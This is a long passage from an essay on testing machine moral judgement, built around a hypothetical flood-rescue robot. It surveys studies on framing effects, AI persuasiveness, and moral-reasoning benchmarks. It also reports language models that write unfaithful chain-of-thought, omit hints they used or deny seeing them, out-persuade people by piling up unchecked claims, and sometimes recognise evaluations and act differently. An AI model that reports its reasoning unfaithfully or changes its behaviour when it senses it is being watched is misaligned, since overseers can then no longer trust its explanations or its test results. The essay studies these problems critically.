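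In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), Soyoung Oh and Vera Demberg found that models' answers were highly sensitive to how researchers presented the options. Even changing the labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered the answers. Oh and Demberg concluded that earlier claims about how closely the models' moral judgements matched those of humans were unsound, because the format of the questions had distorted the results.

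Wording affects people too. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes for fighting a disease. When the description gave the number of lives each would save, 72% chose the programme with the certain outcome. When it gave the number of deaths instead, only 22% did, although the outcomes were the same. So it would be unfair to dismiss a machine just because rewording a question changes its verdict. Testers should reword the questions for humans as well and compare how much the machine's answers and the humans' answers change.

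A decision record is therefore worth less if testers put each dilemma to a model in only one wording, because another wording might have produced the opposite answer. A better test would put each dilemma in several forms that don't differ morally, and give credit only when the answer stays the same. It would also include versions that do differ morally, as in the test that Fischer and Ravizza's account suggested, because otherwise a machine that gives the same answer to everything would pass.

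### From the test to the next flood

Suppose the robot has done well in a long, blinded comparison with reworded cases and a separate count of grave errors. Before relying on it, the agency still has to infer that it will do as well in the next flood, and this inference is only as good as the match between the test and the flood. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm think it will always be possible to find special cases, outside the context the designers had in mind, where a given system fails. A robot trained on rivers bursting their banks may be unable to deal with a chemical plant upstream.

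We don't demand that human officials pass a test on every strange case they might meet, because we know roughly which abilities go together in people. An official who sets sensible priorities in floods will probably also know not to send a boat into burning fuel. We have much less experience of which abilities go together in machines, and they may not fail where a person would. This is a reason to choose test cases that differ from one another as much as possible, and to include some that would seem too easy to ask a human official.

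The circumstances of a test can also change what it measures. In a written dilemma, the relevant facts are already picked out, and the pressure of a real situation is missing. Language models can also sometimes recognise a test, as Needham, Edkins and colleagues found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), and might then behave differently from how they would in use.

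The agency could narrow the gap by running the robot during real floods while officials continued to make the decisions. Each night the robot would record where it would have sent the boats, and judges could compare its choices with the officials' without knowing which were the robot's. The robot would have to work from the same confused reports as everyone else, and would have little evidence that this was a trial. The comparison would be least informative where the robot and the officials disagreed, because the agency would know what happened to the people at both addresses after the officials' choice, but could only estimate how many would have lived if the boats had gone where the robot would have sent them.

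## Does a convincing justification show good moral judgement?

If the robot and the officials would have sent the boats to different places, the agency can ask both for their reasons. Moor expected reasons to be better evidence in ethics than decisions, because people can examine the reasons even when nobody can tell whether the decision was correct.

Moor's test requires "persuasive" justifications, which could mean justifications that do persuade people or ones that deserve to. Moor probably meant the second, because later in the same article he asks whether robots are offering "good justifications". The difference hardly mattered in practice in 2007, when no machine could defend its moral decisions in fluent prose, but it matters a great deal now that language models can.

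### Persuasion, soundness and ability

A justification is persuasive if the people who hear it tend to accept it. It is sound if what it says is true, the considerations it gives support the decision, and it leaves out nothing that would have changed the decision. Moor's induction from observed cases to new ones also requires the justification to come from an ability that would let the same decision-maker decide well and give sound reasons in the new cases.

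People often have some of these properties without the others. A barrister can win over a jury with a bad argument, and an exhausted nurse may have excellent reasons for her triage but explain them so badly that nobody believes her. A student who has memorised a model answer about euthanasia can give a persuasive and sound justification, then have nothing to say when the examiner changes the case slightly.

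Suppose the aid robot defends its decision to send the first boats to the hospital like this:

> The hospital had 210 patients, more than four times as many people as the nursing home, and some of them could not have survived a loss of power. It was also the only place in the district that could treat people injured elsewhere in the flood. The nursing home's residents were vulnerable, and a night of waiting would frighten them. But there were only six boats, and the priority had to be saving the most lives and protecting the service everyone else depended on.

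Every sentence of this could be true. But the robot doesn't mention that the hospital had a working generator and dry upper floors, or that water had already reached the ground floor of the nursing home, where few residents could manage the stairs. Only the hospital could have waited until morning. The remark about vulnerability even makes it sound as if the robot had considered the residents' situation. Someone who hadn't read that evening's reports couldn't have noticed the omission. One warning sign is that the robot could have given the same speech if the nursing home had been completely dry.

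### How people rate a machine's reasons

Aharoni and colleagues tested how persuasive people find a machine's moral reasons, using GPT-4, which was among the best language models at the time but is now several generations old. They recruited a representative sample of US adults, of whom 299 completed the survey and 286 passed the attention checks. Each participant read ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or wasn't wrong. Half the acts were moral offences, such as holding someone at gunpoint, and half were breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair. The researchers took the other from the best answers written by a class of 68 philosophy undergraduates.

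The participants first compared ten pairs of passages, each with one by a human and one by GPT-4. They did not know that a machine had written any of them, and only seven guessed. For each pair, they said which writer was more intelligent, more virtuous and so on, or that they had no preference. On intelligence, the median participant chose GPT-4 in three more pairs than the human. The median lead was two pairs for rationality and for agreement, and one for trustworthiness, virtue and fairness. There was no reliable difference in compassion.

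GPT-4 therefore passed a version of the comparative moral Turing test, but on easy material. Almost everybody knows that armed robbery is wrong, and the description was only one sentence long, so neither writer had much to overlook. In the robbery pair, the student wrote that the gunman had hurt an innocent man and robbed a hard-working person to feed his addiction, while GPT-4 wrote about the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. Nothing in the description indicates whether the victim worked hard, so participants may have had a good reason to prefer GPT-4's passage. They may also just have liked its vocabulary, and the ratings don't show which.

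The researchers then told participants that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked them which one. Depending on the pair, between 58% and 82% of participants chose correctly, and 80% of participants were right more than half the time. When asked how the passages differed, 70% mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, even though the researchers had told GPT-4 to keep its answers short. Many participants also thought the machine's passages were less emotional. Participants gave these explanations after learning that a computer was involved, so some of the explanations may be guesses, and Aharoni and colleagues think the higher quality of GPT-4's passages may itself have been a clue. But if people could recognise the machine by its style, that style may also have improved its ratings.

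In 2025 Danica Dillion and colleagues set a harder test, comparing a language model's moral reasoning with that of ordinary Americans and of a newspaper's ethics columnist. A columnist is much closer than a student to the good human decision-makers Moor had in mind. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, summarise the result as showing that a model can rival an expert ethicist in *perceived* moral expertise. But perceived expertise is still the audience's impression, and an audience that would accept the robot's speech about the hospital might also see considerable expertise in it.

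### Out-arguing the champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that only people and machines with good judgement can persuade a careful audience. Its four experiments, with 6,923 people, compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, ten positions on British policy, and were paid to research them in advance. Members of the public rated their agreement with a position, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again.

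The debaters moved people by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a conversation unrelated to politics. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points further. Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters a tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. This coaching narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

Making the AI write as slowly and as briefly as a person did close the gap. These limits cut the number of checkable claims it made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The total number of claims predicted how far people were persuaded better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at spotting inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. Most of the effect wore off within five to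 ten months, but an inquiry into a flood would probably want to reach its verdict before then.

The experiments covered political positions rather than moral dilemmas, and they didn't test whether the same AI could argue equally well for the opposite side. Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research that comes closer to showing this, in which AI systems talked some people out of conspiracy theories and others into them. If a system can do both, its persuasiveness doesn't depend on whether it is right.

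Convincing a panel is weaker evidence of good judgement if robots with poor judgement often do it too. Suppose the agency initially thinks the robot is as likely to have good judgement as poor. If robots with good judgement convince 90% of panels and robots with poor judgement convince 30%, then convincing a panel raises the probability that the robot has good judgement from 50% to 75%. If robots with poor judgement convince 85% of panels, the probability rises only to 51%. The agency could get some idea of how often robots with poor judgement convince panels by having the robot defend the hospital to one panel and the nursing home to another. If it convinces both, the agency has learned mostly that the robot argues well.

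Some evidence suggests that persuasiveness can be informative. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models debating subjective questions were more persuasive when they argued for the side they had favoured when tested beforehand. The researchers took their preliminary results to support the idea that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. This might help the agency detect a robot that was defending a decision that went against its own priorities. It would not help with a robot whose priorities were bad, because that robot would be most persuasive when defending them.

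A defender of Moor could say that he meant an informed audience. Relief workers who have read the evening's reports would notice that the speech about the hospital left out the stairs. Informed audiences probably do help. In the debating experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. The difference is small, but the participants knew far less about British policy than a relief worker knows about floods. But if the panel has to check the speech against the facts, it is checking whether the justification is sound, and its feeling of being convinced adds little.

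### Marking reasons against a list

One way to check whether a justification is sound is to write down in advance what it should contain. For *MoReBench* (2025), Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for judging reasoning about 1,000 dilemmas. In some dilemmas a person asks for advice, and in others an AI system has to act. Most criteria concern whether the reasoning identifies the relevant considerations, proceeds clearly, and explains how conflicting considerations bear on each other. The rest concern whether it offers useful ways forward and avoids harmful or illegal advice. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). A language model marks the reasoning against the criteria, and the researchers compared its marks with those of human experts.

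The dilemmas are meant to have more than one defensible answer. To check that the criteria didn't favour one of them, experts wrote strong cases for opposite conclusions in 30 of the dilemmas. The two sets had almost the same average score, 0.53 and 0.55. So the criteria work as intended, but the agency can't learn from a high score which building should have come first.

The researchers mainly scored the text that a reasoning model produces before its answer, or a summary of that text where the developer doesn't release it in full. Across 14 models from 2025, this text met an average of 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 48% of those about integrating considerations logically. In a chess tutoring dilemma, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to identify that students who rely too heavily on an AI tutor may stop thinking independently and so play worse in tournaments. A model's score was not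 clearly related to its results in mathematics or programming.

A total score can hide an omission like the one in the robot's speech. An average dilemma has 23 criteria with a total weight of about 52, so a justification that met all of them except one with a weight of 3 would still score about 94%. If the missed criterion was to mention that the residents couldn't climb the stairs, the justification would be close to worthless. For the agency's purposes, some omissions should be enough to fail a justification, however well it does on everything else.

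Zhu and Lazar think that *MoReBench* makes models look worse at moral reasoning than they are. They asked models to write marking criteria, as the experts had, instead of essays. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, the lists by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of the experts' criteria, while the same models' essays scored only 68% to 72%. It seems that the models can identify many considerations that they don't mention in an essay. Zhu and Lazar also argue that 44% of the experts' criteria were too specific, which broke *MoReBench*'s rule that a criterion shouldn't depend on one particular line of argument. They had language models rewrite these criteria, which raised the average score of 13 models from 71% to 89%.

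These results are good evidence that current models know which considerations matter in a written dilemma, but weaker evidence that they have good judgement. LLaMA 3.2 3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, covered 81% of the experts' lists. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge for the task, but listing considerations may also just be easy. A long enough list for a flood will include the possibility that some people can't manage stairs. The robot needed to notice that some people couldn't that night, and that this fact should determine its decision.

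Making criteria more general can also let weak justifications pass. The robot's speech fails the criterion "says that the residents could not climb the stairs", but it passes "considers the vulnerability of the people left behind". Zhu and Lazar had a second model review each rewrite, and they were right that an expert's list can penalise a good answer for taking a different route. But *MoReBench*'s experts were also told to make their criteria specific to the dilemma, and specific criteria are the ones that expose a fluent but empty answer. Zhu and Lazar say that a model can write good criteria and still fail in messier situations where it has to work out what matters.

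### Finding the facts that matter

Lazar had worked on that problem a year earlier with Kilov, Hendy and others. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divided moral competence into five tasks: picking out the morally relevant features of a situation, weighing them, saying why they matter, reaching an overall judgement, and recognising what else one would need to know. They gave these tasks to six models, using 12 short scenarios from earlier research, and had 590 people compare the answers in pairs. The comparisons also included human answers, which were the best from 22 people who weren't philosophers.

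No model did significantly worse than the humans on any of the five tasks. GPT-4o did best at picking out relevant features, but its lead was modest. Under the statistical model that Kilov and colleagues fitted, people would prefer GPT-4o's answer to the human one about 58% of the time.

But those scenarios, like most written dilemmas, came with the relevant facts already picked out. Kilov and colleagues point out that someone who comes across an injured person in the street has to see for herself that the injury matters and the day of the week doesn't. So for a second experiment they wrote 12 new scenarios that buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. This time, several of the models did significantly worse than humans at identifying the relevant features.

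The models in that experiment are now old, and newer ones may do better. But Zhu and Lazar cite a more recent study by Shaw and colleagues (2026), in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. The agency should therefore give the aid robot the whole radio log, not a tidy summary, before asking it to justify a decision. The log might contain hundreds of messages about blocked roads, missing pets and broken pumps, and only one about the stairs.

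### Will the next justification be as good?

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally acceptable outputs, from moral competence, which is being able to produce them *for morally appropriate reasons*. This is a stricter use of "competence" than Moor's. They worry that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath, which they call the facsimile problem. According to the summary of the roadmap in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), they also emphasise that moral competence depends on many interacting considerations, some of them morally irrelevant. A test that uses only a few familiar considerations can therefore miss a lot.

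A single justification can't show whether a model is only imitating good moral judgement, because a perfect imitation of a good justification is a good justification. The difference should appear across cases. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, looked for it by having nine frontier models each make one decision in each of three simulated jobs. In one job, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a leak. Its instructions forbid it to intervene without a manager's approval, but an engineer asks it to enter the code that would stop the leak. The researchers think either choice is defensible, so they don't score the choice itself.

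The researchers look instead at how the model's choice changes. Rewording the situation shouldn't affect it. As the leak gets worse, from a contained breach to one that poisons a wildlife reserve and a nearby school, the model may change its choice at some point, but it shouldn't keep switching back and forth. Its choices should also be fairly predictable from one run to the next. Finally, when the researchers add that everyone involved prefers one option and everyone in authority permits it, the model should choose that option.

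Libert and colleagues ran 10,500 trials with each model, and none met these conditions across all three jobs. Rewording alone changed how often a model made a given choice by as much as 99 percentage points. A model's performance in one job also didn't predict its performance in another. Three scripted jobs are a narrow basis for a general conclusion about whether performance carries over between jobs, but they are enough to show that it shouldn't be assumed.

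A model like this could write an excellent defence of entering the code one day and an equally good defence of waiting the next, when only the phrasing of the report had changed. Both justifications might be sound, since both options are defensible, and a reader who saw only one would have no reason to worry. The agency should therefore ask for justifications as well as decisions when it tests the robot on reworded and altered cases, and check that the reasons change only when the relevant facts do. Passing would not be enough to show good judgement, since a robot that consistently put the richest district first could be perfectly stable. Libert and colleagues describe their conditions as a minimum for good conduct, not a target.

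### Do we ask any more of people?

One might object that we don't hold humans to this standard. We let a relief official run the boats if she decides well, gives intelligible reasons and listens to criticism, without checking whether she really understands why drowning is bad. In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) defends this kind of functionalism for language models. He assumes that they have no understanding, consciousness or moral agency, and asks only whether they reliably behave as a human moral agent would and can give people satisfactory explanations. He compares such a machine to an actor who plays a virtuous man without being one, but reliably does what the virtuous man would do.

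Brophy accepts that a model may construct its explanation afterwards, without reporting what produced the decision. He calls such an explanation a "sound confabulation" if it is still a coherent and ethically well-reasoned defence of the decision. Psychologists such as Jonathan Haidt have argued that people often do the same, reaching a moral verdict by intuition and finding reasons for it later. So if confabulation disqualifies machines, it seems to disqualify most people too.

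Moor would agree with Brophy that the agency doesn't need to settle whether the robot understands anything. But the comparison with people works less well for justifications than for decisions. If officials often invent their reasons afterwards, that is a reason to trust their justifications less rather than to trust machines' justifications more. We also already judge an official on much more than her speeches. Her colleagues have watched her work for years and know whether she reads the reports.

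A good explanation is also a better sign of ability in a person than in a machine. Good explanations are difficult for people to write, so a good one is a sign of knowledge and attention. Someone who can explain clearly why immobile patients go first has usually dealt with such patients, and will probably think of the stairs next time. A language model can produce a good explanation very easily, and the results with buried facts and reworded reports suggest that a model can write well about a moral problem without handling it reliably.

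None of this refutes functionalism. Brophy asks for reliability as well as intelligible reasons, and his other criteria include picking out the morally relevant details and holding up under pressure. A functionalist can accept every test described here, because each examines only what the machine does and says, but she can't treat the approval of a few hundred readers as a substitute for them. When a human official's decision leads to deaths, the inquiry usually goes beyond her opening statement. Someone who has read the radio log asks when she learned about the water on the ground floor and what she would have done if the generator had failed. The agency could question the robot in the same way, although its answers would be less useful for predicting what it would do in the next flood if the reasons it gave had played no part in its decision.

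## Does the justification tell us why the machine decided as it did?

A justification is faithful if it names the considerations that actually produced the decision. Moor had little reason to ask whether MYCIN's justifications were faithful, because when a physician asked how the program had reached a conclusion, it displayed the rules it had just applied. But a language model writes its explanation as new text, and nothing guarantees that this text matches what led to the decision.

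### How MYCIN explained itself

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes the history tree, a record MYCIN kept while it worked on a case. Each entry held a goal, such as identifying an organism, along with the questions MYCIN had asked, the rules it had tried, and the reason any rule had failed. When a physician asked how MYCIN had concluded that an organism was *E. coli*, a separate routine looked up that goal and filled in the blanks of a ready-made sentence. In one consultation the answer listed three rules, and MYCIN's confidence in the conclusion rose from 0.47 to 0.55 to 0.74 as it applied them. MYCIN could also explain why it had *not* drawn a conclusion by reporting what had stopped the relevant rules from applying.

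An explanation like this is wrong only if the record or the routine that reads it has a bug. But it can leave out a great deal, as Clancey found when he tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules (*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*). One rule says not to prescribe tetracycline to a child under eight. The reason is that the drug settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but nobody had put this into the program, so MYCIN could cite the rule but not explain the reason for it. It also couldn't explain the order of its questions. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because somebody had typed in the alcoholism rule first.

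MYCIN's justifications accurately reported the rules it had used but often left out the reasons for those rules. A physician who knew that tetracycline can stain children's developing teeth could see that the tetracycline rule was sensible, but the program did not contain that information.

### One decision, two explanations

Imagine two versions of the aid robot, both of which send the first boats to the hospital. One applies rules, as MYCIN did. When the agency asks for its reasons, it prints this:

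> I used rule 12 to conclude that the hospital has first priority. Under rule 12, the first boats go to a building in the flood zone if no other building in the zone holds more people. According to message 41, there were 210 people in the hospital.

The other is a language model that reads the evening's reports and names a destination. It writes this:

> The hospital had to come first. Some of its patients could not have survived a loss of power, and the whole district relied on it for emergency care.

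The first explanation is crude but very useful. Anyone who knows about the stairs at the nursing home can see from it that rule 12 is based only on the number of people. The agency knows what to fix, and that the robot will go to the building with the most people until somebody fixes it.

The second is a better argument for going to the hospital. But perhaps the model chose the hospital because it was listed first in that evening's report, and the model tends to pick whichever site comes first. If the next report listed the nursing home first, the model would send the boats there and explain, just as fluently, that people who can't climb stairs must take priority.

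A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text so far. When it explains a decision, that text usually includes the decision, so the model can write a plausible defence whatever caused the decision. Training may not help much, because people who rate explanations can tell whether an explanation sounds sensible, but usually not whether it gives the real cause. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) applies this worry to moral explanations. It reports that models consistently use the language of what the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg called post-conventional morality, the stage at which people appeal to universal principles, and suggests that this may be a surface effect of training.

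Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because the reasoning comes first, it can influence the answer. To test whether it does, researchers have altered it. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments in which they cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If a model gives the same answer after someone has corrupted its reasoning, the answer probably didn't depend on the written steps. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models can reach the correct answer despite such changes.

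### Changing what should not matter

The agency could test whether the order of the list matters by giving the robot the same reports with the nursing home at the top. It should do this many times, because a model may give different answers to identical questions. If the robot now usually chooses the nursing home, the order affected its decision. If none of its explanations mentions the order, they have left out something that helped produce the decision.

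The agency could also test the reason the robot gave. The robot said that some patients couldn't survive a loss of power, so the agency could remove those patients from the report and see whether the decision changes. If it doesn't, the stated reason may have had no effect. It may also have been one of two reasons, each sufficient alone, so the agency would have to remove both together as well as each separately.

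The best-known early experiment of the first kind, reported in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), also tested the effect of order. Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, and rearranged the options so that the correct answer in every example was "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning that supported that answer without mentioning the pattern. Across 13 kinds of reasoning task, biases like this lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models tested, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, are now obsolete.

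In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models that write long chains of thought. They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer, and looked at cases where a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so looking thorough is no sign that an explanation is faithful. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes other cases in which models used a hint but denied seeing one.

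*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that an explanation can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to notice a real consideration, which then determines its decision. An explanation that gives only this consideration is incomplete but not false, much as an official might explain why the nursing home came first without adding that a colleague had reminded her about the stairs. But the omission matters to the agency, which wants to know what will happen on a night when nobody reminds her.

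Planted hints are also artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions instead. If a model answers yes when asked whether the hospital is nearer than the nursing home, and yes again when asked whether the nursing home is nearer, it may support each answer with different reasoning. At least one answer is wrong, and something other than the stated reasoning probably explains why both are yes. Models that reason at length did better on these tests but were still not entirely faithful.

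Moral verdicts can depend on features that an explanation is unlikely to mention. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Trivial edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts, which is little more than chance, since the models changed 4% to 13% of their verdicts when asked about the original posts again. But 24.3% of the verdicts changed when the researchers retold the same conflict from a different point of view, for example by calling the narrator "the main person". A judge might have a good reason to trust a first-person story less, but a faithful explanation would then have to give that reason as well as discuss how the people behaved.

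The format of the request mattered even more. Structured formats, including one that asked for the explanation before the verdict, produced the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. A model that gives its verdict first can't have based it on an explanation it hasn't written yet.

### Does the explanation predict the next decision?

Newer models fall for planted hints less often, so these tests reveal less than they used to. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures whether a model's explanations help a reader predict what the model will do in similar cases, as they should if they reveal how the model decides.

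They tested 18 models, the newest from late 2025, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from medicine, business and ethics. In each pair, one of the 18 decided the first case and explained its decision. Other language models then predicted its decision in the second case, once without seeing the explanation and once after reading it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

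$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5% of the time without explanations and 82.05% of the time with them. The explanations raised accuracy by 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, a score of about 35%. All 18 models had positive scores, from 11% to 37%. This is the best evidence so far that models' explanations contain some true information about how the models decide.

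The result for moral decisions was much worse. In dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should hit, the average score was 6.0%, the lowest of the seven subjects, while the highest was 42.8%, for predicting diabetes. Mayne and colleagues caution that the subjects differ in many ways. Six of the smaller models also pulled the average down because their explanations made the predictions worse, so the larger models must have done somewhat better than 6.0%. Still, car dilemmas are simple compared with a flood. Mayne and colleagues note that an earlier study also found models less faithful on ethical questions.

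One of their examples shows how badly a justification can mislead a reader. If the car continues straight ahead, it will kill four men, and if it swerves, it will kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not actively intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. The four men died in both cases, which fits a rule of sparing women but not the stated principle. One pair of answers could be a fluke, but Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same on this question.

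The principle is a respectable justification, and a panel that saw only the first case might have judged GPT-5.2 favorably. But the panel would also have wrongly predicted what the model would do next.

Mayne and colleagues also checked whether a model explains its own answers better than an outsider could. They replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer but had no access to how the first model reached it. The models' own explanations did better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, so a well-informed guess could provide about nine tenths of the benefit.

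### Do people know why they decide?

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that human explanations are also mostly well-informed guesses. *Telling More Than We Can Know* describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it had influenced them when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people answer such questions from general ideas about why anyone would choose a pair of stockings, which an onlooker could do equally well.

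Moral judgements may be no different. Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues told students about a brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using two kinds of contraception, and are glad they did. Most students said it was wrong. When they mentioned birth defects or emotional harm, the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled these out. Many gave up their reasons but still said they just knew it was wrong. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that the reasons come after the verdict. Edward Royzman and colleagues objected in 2015 that many people don't believe such a story could end without harm. If so, the students' first reasons may have been their real ones, even though they failed to defend them against a persistent interviewer.

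Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg avoided this difficulty in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012) with a magic trick. They asked 160 people to mark how far they agreed with a series of moral statements on a clipboard. As a participant turned the page, a patch of paper stuck to the back of the board and came away, revealing two statements altered to mean the opposite of the originals. Someone who had agreed that a government should be able to monitor citizens' emails now appeared to have agreed that it shouldn't. The researchers then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them. Of the participants, 69% missed at least one of the two reversals, and many argued coherently for the position they had just rejected. Their reasons can't have produced the original answers, because they supported the opposite view.

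So anyone who dismisses a machine's justifications because they may be unfaithful should be wary of people's justifications too. But people's explanations have an advantage that these experiments don't measure, which is that they commit the speaker. If an official tells an inquiry that immobile residents come first, her colleagues will remember it, and in the next flood she will probably try to act accordingly, even if the reason played no part in her first decision. Invented reasons can even change what people think. In 2018, Strandberg and others found that people who had accepted a reversed answer about politics, especially those who had explained it, still leaned towards that position a week later.

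A language model that begins each flood with no record of the last one has no such commitment. The agency could supply one by including the robot's earlier justifications in its instructions. It would then have to rerun the tests to see whether the robot follows those justifications.

### Can we leave out the inner workings?

Weizenbaum objected to the bases on which computers decide. Moor complained in 1979 that Weizenbaum hadn't made clear whether he meant a computer's internal operation or the justifications it could give. The distinction mattered little for MYCIN, because its justifications were a report on its internal operation. But a language model can give justifications that don't match its internal operation, so Moor's claim that good enough performance makes it unnecessary to look inside should be reconsidered.

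Even if its justifications are unfaithful, a robot that gives excellent reasons for its priorities after repeated floods can evidently find excellent reasons. An official could use that ability by asking the robot to list the considerations on each side and then deciding for herself. But Moor wanted to infer that the robot would decide well next time. If one process selects the destination and another writes the defence, good defences are little evidence that the first process works well. The agency would then have to rely mostly on the decision record, which Moor considered the weaker evidence in ethics.

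In principle, Moor can still avoid looking inside the machine. Every test described so far, apart from interfering with the written reasoning, uses only the situations a model receives and the decisions and explanations it produces. An agency that varied the cases widely enough could discover whether the robot's reasons predict its decisions. This would extend his method, since he asked whether the justifications were good, not whether they were faithful.

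In practice, a tester can't vary everything, so she has to suspect that the order of the list matters before she can test it. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, imagine a program that courts use to predict reoffending, which rates anyone named Aloysius as an extreme risk. The name is so rare that the rule would almost never affect the program's overall accuracy. No one would think to test for it, but someone reading a list of the program's rules would find it immediately.

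Nobody can read a large neural network in this way, but researchers can experiment on its parts. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) gave 14 models pairs of nearly identical sentences ending in "is morally" and measured whether each model assigned a higher probability to a next word such as "justified" or "wrong". The researchers then copied the output of single components from one sentence to the other. In every model, copying the output of some components shifted the model's moral answer.

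This evidence about causes doesn't depend on the model's description of itself, but it is far from showing the model's reason. A component that affects the verdict on stealing medicine might respond to the wrongness of theft, to the breaking of any rule, or only to the word "stealing". The same study examines whether models use the same components to judge a theft, a rude remark and a risky shortcut. Investigators of the flood would need to know whether the robot had taken the stairs into account. An experiment on its components could help only if someone had first worked out which of them, if any, represented information about the stairs.

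Moor was therefore right that evidence of a machine's inner workings is not essential in principle, but he was too optimistic about how far justifications could replace it for machines unlike MYCIN.

### What the residents are owed

So far, the agency has wanted faithful justifications so that it can predict what the robot will do. The nursing home's residents and their families may instead want to know whether anyone considered them at all.

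Grant and colleagues argue that people who make important decisions about others owe them due consideration, a duty that covers how they decide as well as what they disclose. A judge who sets bail by flipping a coin wrongs the defendant, even if she admits it. Some of these duties concern finding the facts. If a neurologist testifies that a brain tumour caused a defendant's past crimes and that surgeons have removed it, a judge may not ignore this just because a generally accurate program has rated him dangerous. Decision-makers must also leave out some facts, such as an applicant's race. Other duties concern what to do once the facts are known. An employer who has promised someone a job must give that promise some weight.

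By this standard, the residents had a claim that the robot consider the stairs, since the information was in that evening's reports and would have helped them. They also had a claim that it not count their poverty against them. An unfaithful justification can hide a failure to meet either claim. The robot might write that it had weighed the residents' vulnerability when it had chosen the first site on the list. The families would be no better off than the defendant whose judge flipped a coin, and they wouldn't know how the decision had been made.

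Grant and colleagues conclude that decision-makers often have a strong reason not to rely on systems whose rules nobody can know. But the evidence about stockings and emails suggests that human decision-makers are opaque in the same way. Grant and colleagues accept that their argument also counts against human judgement to some extent, but they point to simple statistical models with readable rules as a third option. These models often predict about as well as opaque ones, and often better than experts.

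A simple model works better for bail than for floods because somebody has to enter the facts, and the difficulty that evening was finding one message about stairs in a long radio log. An agency could have a language model extract the facts and a short list of published rules choose the destination. The explanation of the choice would then be faithful by construction, as MYCIN's were. If the language model had missed the stairs, the explanation would show that the rules were applied without any information about them, and the families could at least point that out.

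According to Grant and colleagues, even this might not be enough, because for some decisions people are owed consideration by a moral agent. They imagine exact computer models of jurors, which would reach the same verdicts as the real jurors by the same rules. Using the models instead of the jurors to convict people still seems wrong to them, although no one could complain about the rules. They think a juror who reasons carefully about a defendant shows him a respect that a program cannot.

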